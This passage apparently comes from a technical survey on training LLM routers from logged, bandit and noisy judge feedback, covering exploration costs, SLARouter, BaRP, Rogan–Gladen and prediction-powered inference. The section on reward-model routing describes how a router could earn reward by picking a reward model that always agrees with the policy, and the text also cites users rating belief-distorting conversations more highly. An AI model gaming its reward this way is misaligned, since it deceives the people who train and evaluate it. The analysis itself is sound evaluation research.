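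Operators may want to change the cost weight λ without training a new router each time. For a fixed query, each model's utility falls linearly as λ rises, so the best choice changes at only a few values of λ. Tsiourvas and colleagues use this to build a network that interpolates between routers trained for two neighbouring values of λ. On SPROUT, at five values of λ not used in its training, the network's utility was within about half a point of the utility of routers trained for those values.

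### How realistic was the simulated log?

To create the log, Tsiourvas and colleagues picked model t for each query with probability proportional to e^(aₜ), where aₜ is the model's accuracy on that query. If accuracy is either 0 or 1, a model that got the query right was about 2.7 times as likely to enter the log as one that got it wrong. A real router can't know in advance which models will get a query right. The recorded features can't fully predict this, so the log fits poorly with the ignorability assumption the method relies on.

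This selection makes every model look more accurate than it is. If a model is right on 30% of queries with some set of features, and its successes are unrelated to those of the other models, its logged accuracy would be about 54%. Under the same assumption, a model that is right on 80% would have a logged accuracy of 92%. The two models stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 38.

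As with random label flips, the smaller gap matters once the decision also depends on cost. This may be one reason neural-network regression fell further behind complete labels as λ rose, from 2.7 points at λ = 0 to 4.5 at λ = 1,000.

The simulated log also covered every model unusually well. With 13 models, even a model that got the query wrong while all the others got it right had a 3% chance of selection, and no model's chance exceeded 18%. Because these propensities were fairly even, the weighting had little to correct, which helps to explain why doubly robust utilities added so little. The correction would be more useful but less stable on logs from a real router that sends some kinds of queries to one model 90% of the time.

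The researchers also added the name of the source benchmark to each query before computing its embedding, which gives the router the query's source, such as a mathematics test or a set of graduate-level science questions. Real users provide no such label, so predicting outcomes from live queries would probably be harder.

A more convincing test would use a real router's log, with its actual propensities, and check the estimates by running the other models on a random sample of the logged queries.

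### The GPT-5 router

According to OpenAI's system card, the router that launched with GPT-5 in August 2025 chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. It based the choice on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals including when users switched models, preference rates and measured correctness.

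When a user switches models, the log can be more informative than ordinary bandit feedback. If a user gets a poor answer from the fast model and tries the reasoning model, the log may contain both models' answers to the same query. But this happens only if the user notices the problem and bothers to switch. If the user accepts a confident mistake, the log has no second answer to compare. Another user may switch away from the reasoning model only because it is slow. The queries on which users switch are therefore a selected sample, and the switches reflect users' patience as well as answer quality.

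The system also switched models when users reached their usage limits, sending their remaining queries to smaller "mini" models. If the log omitted this switch, it would be a hidden confounder, since users who reach the limit may ask different questions from everyone else. If the log recorded it, the switch could improve coverage, because it sent queries to smaller models for a reason largely unrelated to the queries' difficulty. OpenAI's public description does not cover whether or how the training corrected for selection.

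Fortune (2025) reported that many people blamed the router for GPT-5's disappointing debut. According to The Decoder, some users suspected that OpenAI was using it to steer costly requests to cheaper models. OpenAI responded by letting users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

OpenAI has since removed most automatic switching. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it ended for Free and Go users on 11 December 2025 and for Plus and Pro users on 14 September 2026, although ChatGPT can still switch models for safety. As of December 2026, users on most plans choose how much the model thinks, but ChatGPT can still add reasoning automatically for Business customers (*ChatGPT Business models and limits*). Most Enterprise and Edu workspaces no longer have automatic switching to higher thinking levels, but those set up for specialised medical routing still do (*ChatGPT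 Enterprise and Edu models and limits*).

OpenAI said it removed the feature for free users "to maximize choice". Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, gives cost as the motive, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points to people's expectation that faster is better. None of these accounts shows that biased training data made the router fail.

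The change affects what OpenAI could learn from its newer logs. When users choose the thinking level themselves, their reasons mostly go unrecorded and may also affect how they rate the answer. Model comparisons based on these logs would be subject to the hidden confounding that Jin and Syrgkanis describe.

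## Gathering better routing feedback by exploration

If an old router never sent a certain kind of query to a model, its log can't show how well the model would have done on it. An operator can prevent this by exploring, which means sending a few queries to models chosen at random. Every model then has a known, nonzero propensity on every kind of query, so the estimators for logged data can work. The random choices are also independent of hidden factors such as a customer's subscription. But some users get a worse answer, and some queries go to a more expensive model than they need.

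### What random routing costs

In the earlier example, half the queries are easy and half are hard. The cheap model succeeds on 90% of easy queries and 30% of hard ones, and the strong model on 95% and 80%. Suppose the router sends easy queries to the cheap model at 0.1 cents each and hard ones to the strong model at 1 cent each. The operator assigns 40 of every 1,000 queries by coin flip, and on average 20 of those go to the model the router would have chosen.

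Exploration changes which model answers the other 20 queries. Sending ten hard queries to the cheap model loses five successes and saves 9 cents. Sending ten easy queries to the strong model gains half a success and costs 9 cents more. Overall, exploration results in 4.5 fewer successes per 1,000 queries, with no change in spending.

In return, the operator gets ten results for the cheap model on hard queries. A success rate estimated from ten results has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 84 results, so the operator would have to explore at this rate for 8,400 queries and accept about 38 fewer successes.

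Running every model on every query would show all the outcomes, but as Taberner-Miller points out in *ParetoBandit* (2026), it would multiply the cost by the number of models. ParetoBandit explores more selectively. It picks the model with the highest value of

estimated quality + uncertainty bonus − cost penalty

The bonus shrinks as a model collects results on similar queries. The penalty rises when recent spending exceeds the operator's ceiling, so it also limits spending on exploration. Old results gradually lose weight, so the router keeps rechecking models whose quality may have changed. In a test on 1,824 prompts, the router learned how to use a newly added model within about 142 requests, including a short phase of forced trials.

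However, this score involves almost no randomness, so the log is poorly suited to inverse propensity weighting. Exploration that helps the current router may not help much when a different router is trained on the current router's log.

### SLARouter

SLARouter, from Woisetschläger, Mammadli and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Optimal LLM Routing with Limited User Feedback under User Satisfaction Guarantees*, tries to satisfy a minimum share α of users at the lowest cost. It sends request number t to a random model with probability

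c / t^(1/4)

With the default c of 0.1, this probability is 3.2% at the 100th request and 1% at the 10,000th. The total number of random requests grows without limit, roughly in proportion to t^(3/4), so the router keeps learning while the average loss from exploration falls towards zero. But rare exploration makes a log harder to reuse. With four models, each has a 0.25% chance of a random call at the 10,000th request, so such a call would need a weight of 400 when the log is reweighted.

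A neural network predicts the chance that each model's answer will satisfy the user. It trains only on rated answers to the randomly routed requests. Each model was equally likely to receive each of these requests, so there is no selection bias to correct. However, the method doesn't use the ratings on all the other requests, which are a lot of data. An outcome regression could use those too if the log recorded everything the routing depended on.

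A running total Q, which the paper calls a virtual queue, tracks how far the service has fallen short of its target. After each request,

Q becomes max(0, Q + α − s)

where s is 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one. If α is 0.8, a dissatisfied user adds 0.8 and a satisfied one removes 0.2. When choosing between two models on a request that isn't random, the router picks the expensive one if

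gain in predicted satisfaction > V · extra cost / Q

where V sets how much cost matters. This is the rule m(q) > w with a threshold that falls as Q grows. If the user gives no rating, the predicted satisfaction replaces s. The proof guarantees the target only in the long run and only up to an error that depends on the accuracy of these predictions.

Woisetschläger and colleagues tested SLARouter on 11 benchmarks with four Qwen 3.5 models. They counted a correct answer as a satisfied user, and the routers received 20% of these labels. The table gives averages over the benchmarks, whose average target was 70%. CARROT and MESS+ are earlier routers designed for complete feedback.

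| Method | Energy used (MJ) | Satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SLARouter | 0.59 | 70.7 |
| MESS+ | 0.59 | 68.7 |
| CARROT | 0.74 | 71.6 |
| Causal LLM Routing | 1.31 | 71.8 |
| Always the 35B model | 0.55 | 73.2 |

The paper's headline saving of up to 2.2 times is relative to Causal LLM Routing (Tsiourvas et al.) and includes the energy used to train that older router. The researchers also tuned that router's cost weight λ on a coarse grid and chose zero on five benchmarks, so it ignored cost on those five. On one of them, the planning test ACPBench, it satisfied 71.8% of users when the target was 65%. A finer grid might have narrowed the gap.

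On nine of the 11 benchmarks, one fixed model would have met the target using less energy than SLARouter. An operator would not know in advance which model that was, but a short random trial might identify it.

It is also unclear how much the predictor learned. ACPBench has 1,800 requests, and the default schedule would route only about 37 of them at random. At a 20% feedback rate, about seven of those would have labels. The paper reports that violations fell sharply once 90 ACPBench interactions had feedback, so either most of that feedback updated only the queue or the run explored more than the default.

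### A judge in place of silent users

When users give no feedback, SLARouter can ask GPT-5.4 whether an answer is correct. With reasoning enabled, the judge agreed with the benchmarks' answer keys, which stood in for user feedback, on 94.4% of ACPBench answers and 87.9% of answers to GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Without reasoning, agreement fell to 68% and 62%. These figures show how well the judge checks answers, but not whether it can predict users' feedback.

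Even the better judge's errors could affect whether a service meets its target. On GPQA, the judge accepted 12.9% of wrong answers and rejected 10.9% of correct ones. Under the earlier noise equation, a router that relied only on this judge's ratings would record a 45% success rate when the true rate was about 42%.

### When silence is not random

SLARouter's guarantees assume that every answer is equally likely to be rated. Woisetschläger and colleagues met this condition in their experiments by revealing labels at random. They did not test feedback skewed towards complaints, which they leave to future work.

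If 10% of dissatisfied users rated an answer but only 2% of satisfied users did, every success rate estimated from the ratings would be wrong, even if the operator assigned models at random. The last column shows what the predictor would learn with SLARouter's safeguard against unbalanced ratings.

| Query and model | True success rate | Rate among rated answers | With SLARouter's safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
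| Easy, cheap | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Easy, strong | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Hard, cheap | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Hard, strong | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Without the safeguard, the strong model's gain on easy queries appears to be 0.15 instead of 0.05. If the target is 80%, the queue would also keep growing until the router sent every query to the strong model, because even then only 58% of ratings would be positive. Sending easy queries to the cheap model and hard ones to the strong model would meet the target, with 85% of users satisfied.

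The safeguard gives each model's positive ratings enough extra weight to balance its negative ones. This cancels the difference in response rates but also removes most of the overall difference between the models, because each appears to satisfy about half its users. In the example, the cheap model even appears better on easy queries. Woisetschläger and colleagues saw no notable imbalance in their benchmarks, so their tests would not have revealed this problem.

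If only dissatisfied users respond, every rating is negative and every model appears to satisfy nobody. The operator can still compare models by dividing each model's complaints by all the answers it gave, including unrated ones. If 10% of dissatisfied users complained, the cheap model would get complaints on 7% of hard queries and the strong model on 2%. This 5-point gap is one-tenth of the true gap, and the gap on easy queries would shrink by the same factor. The method fails if dissatisfied users are more likely to complain about one model than another.

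Real ratings can be skewed towards praise as well as complaints. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude and found that users gave more positive ratings than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions, and also to those that showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Getting more users to respond would not correct this skew.

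An operator can choose which answers to have judged instead of relying on ratings that users volunteer. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) does this at regular intervals, picking the past query that adds most to what the existing labels cover. Because the choice doesn't depend on the user's reaction, it avoids the skew in volunteered ratings. With m labels and K models, the paper's bound on the average quality lost per query is proportional to √(K/m), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes four times as many labels. The method still needs a reliable judge, and the proof assumes that quality is a linear function of the query's embedding.

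### BaRP and simulated bandit feedback

BaRP, the router that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns from the outcome of only the model it chose. For each query, it gives every model a probability, picks one at random and receives the reward

quality weight · quality − cost weight · cost

Training makes the router's choice more likely if its reward was above the batch average and less likely if it was below. An added term discourages the router from settling on one model too early. The weights on quality and cost are inputs to the router, so an operator can change the balance without retraining.

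On five familiar tasks, BaRP averaged 73.6%, compared with 65.4% for the best router trained on complete labels and 70.9% for always using the largest model. Complete labels include all the information in bandit feedback, so BaRP's lead over that router must come from other differences between the methods. Its lead over the largest model came entirely from one question-answering task, and both averaged about 81% on the other four. Across all the tasks tested, BaRP's average cost was about a seventh of the largest model's.

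The simulation also provided more feedback per query than live traffic would. It used complete benchmark results, hid all but the chosen model's outcome, and went through the training data 100 times. A model with a 2% chance of being chosen for a query on each pass would have an 87% chance of being tried on it at least once. A live router usually gets one outcome per query and would have to pay for every exploratory answer.

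Wei and colleagues also tried other ways to explore, weighting quality and cost equally. BaRP's training method scored 74.3%, and the best of three standard bandit algorithms scored 65.6%. They attribute the gap to the standard algorithms' linear models, but BaRP scored 74.0% with a linear decision layer, so linearity can't be the main reason.

*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) supplements bandit feedback with estimated rewards. On three benchmarks, this balanced accuracy and cost better than standard algorithms of the same kinds and closed much of the gap to learning with complete feedback.

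### Learning from pairwise preferences

Users may find it easier to choose between two answers than to rate one. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses Thompson sampling to decide which models to compare. The method draws a set of model qualities at random, favouring sets that fit the preferences seen so far, and picks the best model for the query under that draw. It does this twice per query, and the user compares the two answers. The draws vary widely while the evidence is weak, so the router tries many models at first and increasingly picks the same few as evidence accumulates. Because the choices are random, an operator can estimate their propensities by repeating the draws.

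Chiang and colleagues measure the cost of exploration as regret:

regret on one query = best model's utility − average utility of the two models used

If utility is the success rate, comparing the cheap and strong models on a hard query has a regret of 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. This doesn't include what the operator pays for the two answers.

In a first test with off-the-shelf text embeddings, regret kept growing at nearly the same rate, so the router was learning little. The router did much better after the researchers fine-tuned the embeddings on a small set of queries and built in each model's known strengths. On RouterBench, they generated the preferences from a Bradley–Terry model, which matches the method's assumptions. Real users might be less consistent or favour the answer shown first.

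They also used MixInstruct, in which ChatGPT had compared the answers. Removing the 15% of queries that seemed most ambiguous gave worse results than removing 8%, which suggests that some of the discarded queries were informative.

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) limits the expense by setting a budget and a maximum number of comparisons. Its method uses the comparisons to find one model for a user to keep using, so it doesn't route individual queries.

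### Routers that choose reward models

Exploration is harder to evaluate when the router chooses among reward models. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2026), a policy writes two answers, the router picks one of four reward models to label the better answer, and the policy trains on that label with online DPO. The router's choices therefore determine what the policy learns, which changes the answers that the reward models judge next. As a result, a bad exploratory choice can affect later answers too.

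The router also has no independent measure of whether a label was right. Wu and Lu reward it with the negative of the DPO loss, which is low when the label agrees with the policy's current ranking. If the policy's implied reward gap between the answers is 2, the loss is 0.13 for a label that agrees and 2.13 for one that disagrees. The router would therefore get the most reward by choosing a reward model that always agreed with the policy, even though the policy would learn nothing new from its labels.

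Wu and Lu acknowledge this risk. They argue that exploration would change the policy and expose a flattering reward model, and that good reward models give more consistent labels. But a reward model that always favours long answers would also give consistent labels.

A direct test of label accuracy had the router choose reward models for 2,939 pairs with human labels. The full method trains the router on trusted preference data and then updates it with the DPO signal. It chose a reward model that gave the right label 88.2% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the trained router without updates, a difference of about nine pairs. With the DPO signal alone, accuracy was 85.7%, while random choice reached 84.5% and the best single reward model 87.7%. Most of the gain over random choice therefore came from the trusted labels.

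The full method produced the best policies on all five benchmarks in the main experiments. On AlpacaEval 2, for example, its policy won 63.2% of comparisons with the starting model, against 61.9% for the best single reward model.

### Agents that switch models midway

When a router switches models partway through an agent's task, the logged results of the later steps no longer apply. Evaluators often replay old logs anyway, assuming that a model would have done the same thing after a switch as it did in its own run.

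*The Replay Gap* tests this assumption on real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, using 4-billion- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The researchers let one model work on a problem until it stopped, then rebuilt the software environment as it was 30% or 70% of the way through the run and had the other model continue from there. As a control, they also had the original model continue from the rebuilt environment. They ran about 900 attempts, and the rebuilt environments matched the originals almost perfectly.

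The table shows the average share of later steps that a replay would have placed in the correct state.

| Model before and after the fork | Fork at 30% | Fork at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, then 4B (control) | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| 4B, then 14B | 3.2% | 34.4% |
| 14B, then 14B (control) | 73.8% | 85.8% |
| 14B, then 4B | 8.0% | 39.4% |

After an early switch, the first new action differed from the log in 74–77% of cases. Some of this difference is unrelated to switching. In the controls, the 4B model often took a different path when it continued its own work, even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove randomness.

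Switching also changed whether a problem was solved in five cases, involving three problems, while none of the 359 control runs changed the result. Replay predicted the outcome correctly at least 96.6% of the time, but only because nearly every attempt failed. It was wrong in all five cases where either replay or the real run showed a success, missing three real successes and predicting two that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five cases.

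Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the two models solved at most 3% of problems in their ordinary runs. The study shows that replay puts the agent in the wrong states, but it doesn't show that replay would misrank competent routers.

Agent logs can be more useful if the operator chooses models at random and records the probabilities. The importance weight then depends only on those choices, because the same models write the text under the old and new routers. But the weights multiply across steps. With two models and a coin flip at each of ten steps, each sequence of choices has a 1 in 1,024 chance. An operator who only wants to learn when to switch from the cheap model to the strong one could instead pick at random from ten plans: never switch, or switch just before one of steps two to ten. Each plan would then cover a tenth of the tasks, and the largest weight would be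 10.

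## When labels are noisy and data are off-policy

Most corrections for wrong labels assume that the labelled answers resemble the ones the policy will write, and most corrections for off-policy data assume that the labels are right. When both assumptions fail, correcting one problem can make the other worse.

### Noise makes scores depend on which pairs judges compared

Random label flips leave answers in the right order if judges compare every pair equally often, but in off-policy data the logging policy determines which pairs the data contain. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have true rewards of 4, 3.9, 0 and 1.95, so A is slightly better than B. Judges compared A directly with C, but they compared B only with D, and D with C.

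With enough correct labels, the route between two answers doesn't matter. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites proofs that fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers the true rewards when the data follow the model, so the fitted gaps would approach 4 and 3.9. The route affects only how many labels this takes. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error for a pair by treating the comparisons as a network of electrical resistors. Two comparisons in a chain have twice the resistance of a direct one, and higher resistance means a larger error.

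If 20% of labels flip, the route of comparisons changes the ranking itself. A's win rate against C falls from 98% to 79%, a score gap of 1.32. The win rate for each of B's two steps falls from 88% to 73%, a gap of 0.97 per step and 1.94 in total. B now outranks A by 0.62, and collecting more labels doesn't remove that difference.

This happens because flips shrink large gaps more than small ones, so a gap measured through a chain of small steps shrinks less than the same gap measured directly. A gap of 4 split into eight steps of 0.5 would appear as 2.4. Developers who compare each checkpoint only with the previous one create such chains, and could overrate the latest checkpoint relative to a model that judges compared directly with a weak baseline.

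Importance weights can't fix the example. Only one chain of comparisons connects any two of the four answers, so the model fits every observed win rate exactly, however the pairs are weighted. Forward correction restores the true gaps, but only if the assumed flip rate is almost exact. With an assumed rate of 19% instead of the true 20%, the fitted gaps are 3.36 for A and 3.69 for B, which is still the wrong order. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the example fits a separate score for each answer, while a real reward model computes scores from features that many answers share.

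### Importance weights magnify wrong labels

In the earlier router log of 1,000 queries, the cheap model received only 10% of the hard queries, so inverse propensity weighting counts each of those answers ten times. If the judge records one failure on a hard query as a success, the cheap model's estimated success rate rises by 0.01. The same mistake on an easy query, 90% of which went to the cheap model, raises it by only about 0.001. If the judge records 7 of the cheap model's 35 failures on hard queries as successes, the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.67.

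The accuracy of the weighted estimate therefore depends mainly on how often the judge errs on the kinds of answer that get the largest weights, so the judge's overall accuracy on the log is a poor guide to it. Those kinds of answer have the fewest labels to check.

Correcting for flips magnifies each label further. At a flip rate of 20%, the backward correction increases the difference between an accepted and a rejected answer from 1 to 1.67, so a flipped label with a weight of ten counts as much as 16.7 ordinary ones. Weighting this log to estimate the cheap model's success on all queries takes about 5.6 times as much data as unweighted sampling, and the flips multiply that by 2.8, for a total of about 15 times as much.

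The usual ways to limit the damage from wrong labels bring back selection bias. Capping the weights at 5 halves the influence of all labels on hard queries, both wrong and correct, which restores part of the bias. A filter that drops surprising labels could remove the cheap model's 15 successes on hard queries, because that model usually fails on them. Dropping all 15 would lower the estimate from 0.60 to 0.45, the same as if the cheap model had never received a hard query.

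### Doubly robust estimates recover the judged outcome

A doubly robust estimate is right on average if either its predictions or its propensities are right. But it estimates the outcome recorded in the log, so if a judge supplied that outcome, the estimate converges to the judge's approval rate.

Suppose the judge has the style bias from the earlier routing example. It accepts 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones from the cheap model, but 85% and 10% from the strong model.

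| Model | True success rate | Doubly robust estimate from judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.600 | 0.770 |
| Strong | 0.875 | 0.756 |

The order is wrong even with perfect propensities and perfect predictions of the judge's verdicts. The correction term can't reveal the problem, because it compares predicted verdicts with recorded ones and both contain the same bias. Judging more examples only makes the biased estimate more precise, as Frauen and colleagues point out for a judge that favours long answers.

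### A judge's error rates change with the answers

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct an approval rate with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out its use with language-model judges. Let θ be the true success rate and q the share of all answers that the judge accepts. The judge's sensitivity, 1 − μ, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, 1 − ν, is the share of wrong answers it rejects. In these terms, the earlier noise equation is

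q = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · θ + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is J, which determines whether noisy reinforcement learning improves a policy. Applying the backward correction to every verdict and averaging gives the same result.

Suppose a developer measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity on an old model's answers, and both were 0.9. A new model's mistakes are more convincing, so specificity falls to 0.6 while sensitivity stays the same. If the new model's true success rate is 0.50, the judge accepts 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65 of its answers. Correcting with the old rates gives (0.65 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 ≈ 0.69, which increases the error from 0.15 to 0.19. Correcting with the new specificity gives 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.50, the true rate.

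*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this amplification affects any estimator that reuses one model's error rates for another. The correction divides the error from the changed rates by the old J, so the amplification is greatest when the judge is poor. An error of 0.15 becomes 0.19 with J at 0.8, but would become 0.50 with J at 0.3.

A language-model judge's error rate can depend on which agent it is judging. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) had GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash judge code from 35 configurations of one coding agent on 250 SWE-bench Verified issues, using test results as the reference. Gemini accepted between 7.5% and 95% of failed patches, depending on the configuration, and the other two judges' rates varied almost as widely. Among failed patches for the same issue, the judges were more likely to accept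 those from more capable configurations, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 between capability and false acceptance.

Li then compared 20 pairs of successive versions, such as an agent before and after a model upgrade. The difference in success rate computed from raw judge scores was off by 3.8 points on average. A Rogan–Gladen correction using the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points and increased the error in 59 of 60 cases. Sampling noise explains only part of this increase. In simulations where the judge's errors did not depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the error by 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

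The test results are also imperfect. When GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of the failed patches that most judges had accepted, it disputed 23% of the failures. But it did not dispute more of them for stronger agents, so mistakes in the tests are unlikely to explain the trend.

A judge may also apply a different standard from the one the developer cares about. In a test of customer-service agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on retail tasks was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's, but with GPT-6 Sol as the judge, GPT-4o came out 17.8 points ahead. Claude often called a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbade but the reference score did not penalize. Li found that the judge cited this rule in about a third of its reasons for rejecting Claude's successful conversations and in none of its reasons for rejecting GPT-4o's.

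A policy also keeps changing during training, so flip rates measured at the start can go out of date. Li's data come from comparisons of finished agents, so they don't show how quickly this happens within one training run.

The correction also needs enough clean positive and negative labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often recommended films were missing from a catalogue. The specificity estimate was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

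### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects judge scores without estimating the judge's two error rates. The developer has the judge score a large set of answers and collects clean labels for a few of them. The estimate is

judge's average on all answers + average of (clean label − judge's score) on the few

In the example above, the judge accepts 65% of the new model's answers. If the judge also accepts 65% of a clean-labelled sample but people accept only 50% of it, the correction is −0.15, which lowers the estimate from 0.65 to 0.50.

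PPI is also biased if the clean labels come from another model's answers. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves that the bias is the difference between the judge's average errors on the two sets of answers. Unlike Rogan–Gladen, PPI doesn't magnify this difference. The table assumes that the old model also had a success rate of 0.50.

| Method | Clean labels on the old model's answers | Clean labels on the new model's answers |
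|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| PPI | 0.65 | 0.50 |

With a poor judge, PPI saves few labels. With 200 clean labels and no judge, the standard error in the example is 3.5 points. Adding the judge's scores on 10,000 answers lowers it only to 3.4, because the judge is wrong on a quarter of the answers. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less influence when its scores are less informative:

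average clean label + k · (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the few)

Plain PPI uses k = 1. A k of about 0.55 minimises the variance here and lowers the standard error to 3.0 points.

The saving is even smaller when comparing two versions. They mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the few tasks where they differ help show which is better. With 80 labelled tasks, Li found that 95% intervals for the difference between coding agents were 14.9 points wide without the judge, 14.2 with PPI++ and 19.8 with plain PPI. The PPI++ intervals contained the true difference 94% of the time, compared with 80% for intervals based on the judge alone. But half the version pairs differed by less than 5 points, so 80 tasks would often be too few to establish which version was better.

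Fiedler compared the methods on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval entirely below zero. Using separate rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval from 5.9 to 23.7 misses the true value. Mistral Large's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

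When clean labels are scarce, a developer can combine the two approaches. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar et al., 2026) estimates the success rate and the judge's error rates together, but allows only error rates that the clean labels make plausible. This lowered the mean squared error by up to 9%, or up to 30% with answers grouped by the judge's confidence. The method requires the cleanly labeled answers and the judge-labeled answers to come from the same model, so a developer still needs fresh labels.

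### Calibrating judges and checking the calibration

Calibration turns a judge's score into an estimate of the clean label. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit this relationship on a small labelled set, letting it depend on answer length because judges often favour long answers. They then generate new answers from every candidate policy and average each policy's calibrated scores. For each policy, they also collect a few clean labels and check whether the average difference between the clean label and the calibrated score is zero. If it isn't, the developer has to recalibrate or give up on estimating that policy's quality.

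They tested this with five policies on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. The calibration carried over to three of the policies, but it overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31, an error the check caught. Averaged over different amounts of labelled data, the method ranked 94% of policy pairs correctly. GPT-5 supplied the "clean" labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method recovers human judgments. An average error of zero can also hide errors that cancel, for example if the judge overrates medical answers and underrates legal ones.

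Reweighting the old policy's answers ordered only 38–47% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Landesberg and Narayan stabilised the weights until the effective sample size exceeded 80% of the data, but reweighting still failed. They blame poor coverage, because only 19–49% of the logged answers fell in the region that held 90% of a new policy's answers. By their own formula, however, coverage this low multiplies the minimum standard error by only about 1.3 to 2.1. Most of the failure must therefore come from something else, such as differences between the policies within that region or unreliable probabilities. The probabilities do look unreliable, because every weight should have been 1 for a clone of the old policy, yet the raw effective sample size was only 26%.

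A developer with several judges can calibrate them jointly. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Yanran Li (2026) weights each judge's vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy on labelled pairs. A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so the second judge's vote counts for the other answer. Only a judge with 50% accuracy gets no weight. A further step adjusts the combined probability to match how often the combined vote is right.

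On four benchmarks with panels of 38 to 174 judges, calibrating the whole panel gave better probabilities than calibrating the five most accurate judges. On RewardBench 2, the average log loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top five. On JudgeBench, where the best single judges are right about 80% of the time, the losses were 0.016 and 0.019, respectively. A loss of 0.016 means the panel typically gave the right answer a probability of 98%. This improvement over single judges is surprisingly large, given how strongly judges' errors correlate in other studies, and it needs replication.

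The experiments used half of each benchmark for calibration and the other half for testing, so both halves contained the same kinds of answers. Reversing a bad judge's vote would be risky off-policy. If the judge with 30% accuracy were 70% accurate on a new model's answers, the reversed vote would be wrong 70% of the time.

### Combining a confounded log with a small experiment

Once a small randomised experiment and reruns of each model have made a comparison valid, adding a confounded log can still reduce its random error. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six methods that differ in how they use such a log. One fits a single predictor to the log and the experimental data together, and uses the experimental data to decide how much weight to give the log.

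In one test, the method chose among models for summarising news articles. The researchers built the log and the experiment by resampling stored summaries that a language model had scored. The table gives the quality lost by not choosing the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 30 runs.

| Logged ratings | Experimental ratings | Log only | Experiment only | Both, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
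| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0128 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0128 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0123 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helps when the experiment is tiny but stops helping at 200 experimental ratings. The differences may be partly chance, because the experiment-only method never uses the log, yet with 20 ratings it scored 0.0170 in one setting and 0.0140 in another. The log-only method did nearly as well as pooling, which suggests that the simulated confounding did little harm, so the test provides little evidence about logs with severe confounding.

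Adding a doubly robust correction from the experiment lowered the error in the log-only estimates of each model's value from 0.048 to 0.039, but raised the error in the experiment-only estimates from 0.084 to 0.161. With so few ratings, the correction can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias.

In a second test, on coding patches, the best method depended on how quality was defined. One method used the log to learn features such as a patch's size and focus, then fitted a model to predict the experimental outcomes from them. It did well when quality depended mainly on those features, but fell behind once the reward put more than about a quarter of the maximum weight on whether the patch fixed the bug.

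Randomising the choice of model removes confounding but not judge bias, because the proof treats the recorded outcome as the quantity of interest. If the ratings come from a language model that favours long summaries, the method recovers each model's value according to that judge.

### Matching old labels to new answers with optimal transport

OTROPE, the method of Xiang and colleagues, addresses both faults when the clean labels cover only an older model's answers. It keeps PPI's structure but gives more weight to the labelled answers that resemble the new model's:

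judge's average on new answers + sum of wᵢ · (clean labelᵢ − judge's scoreᵢ)

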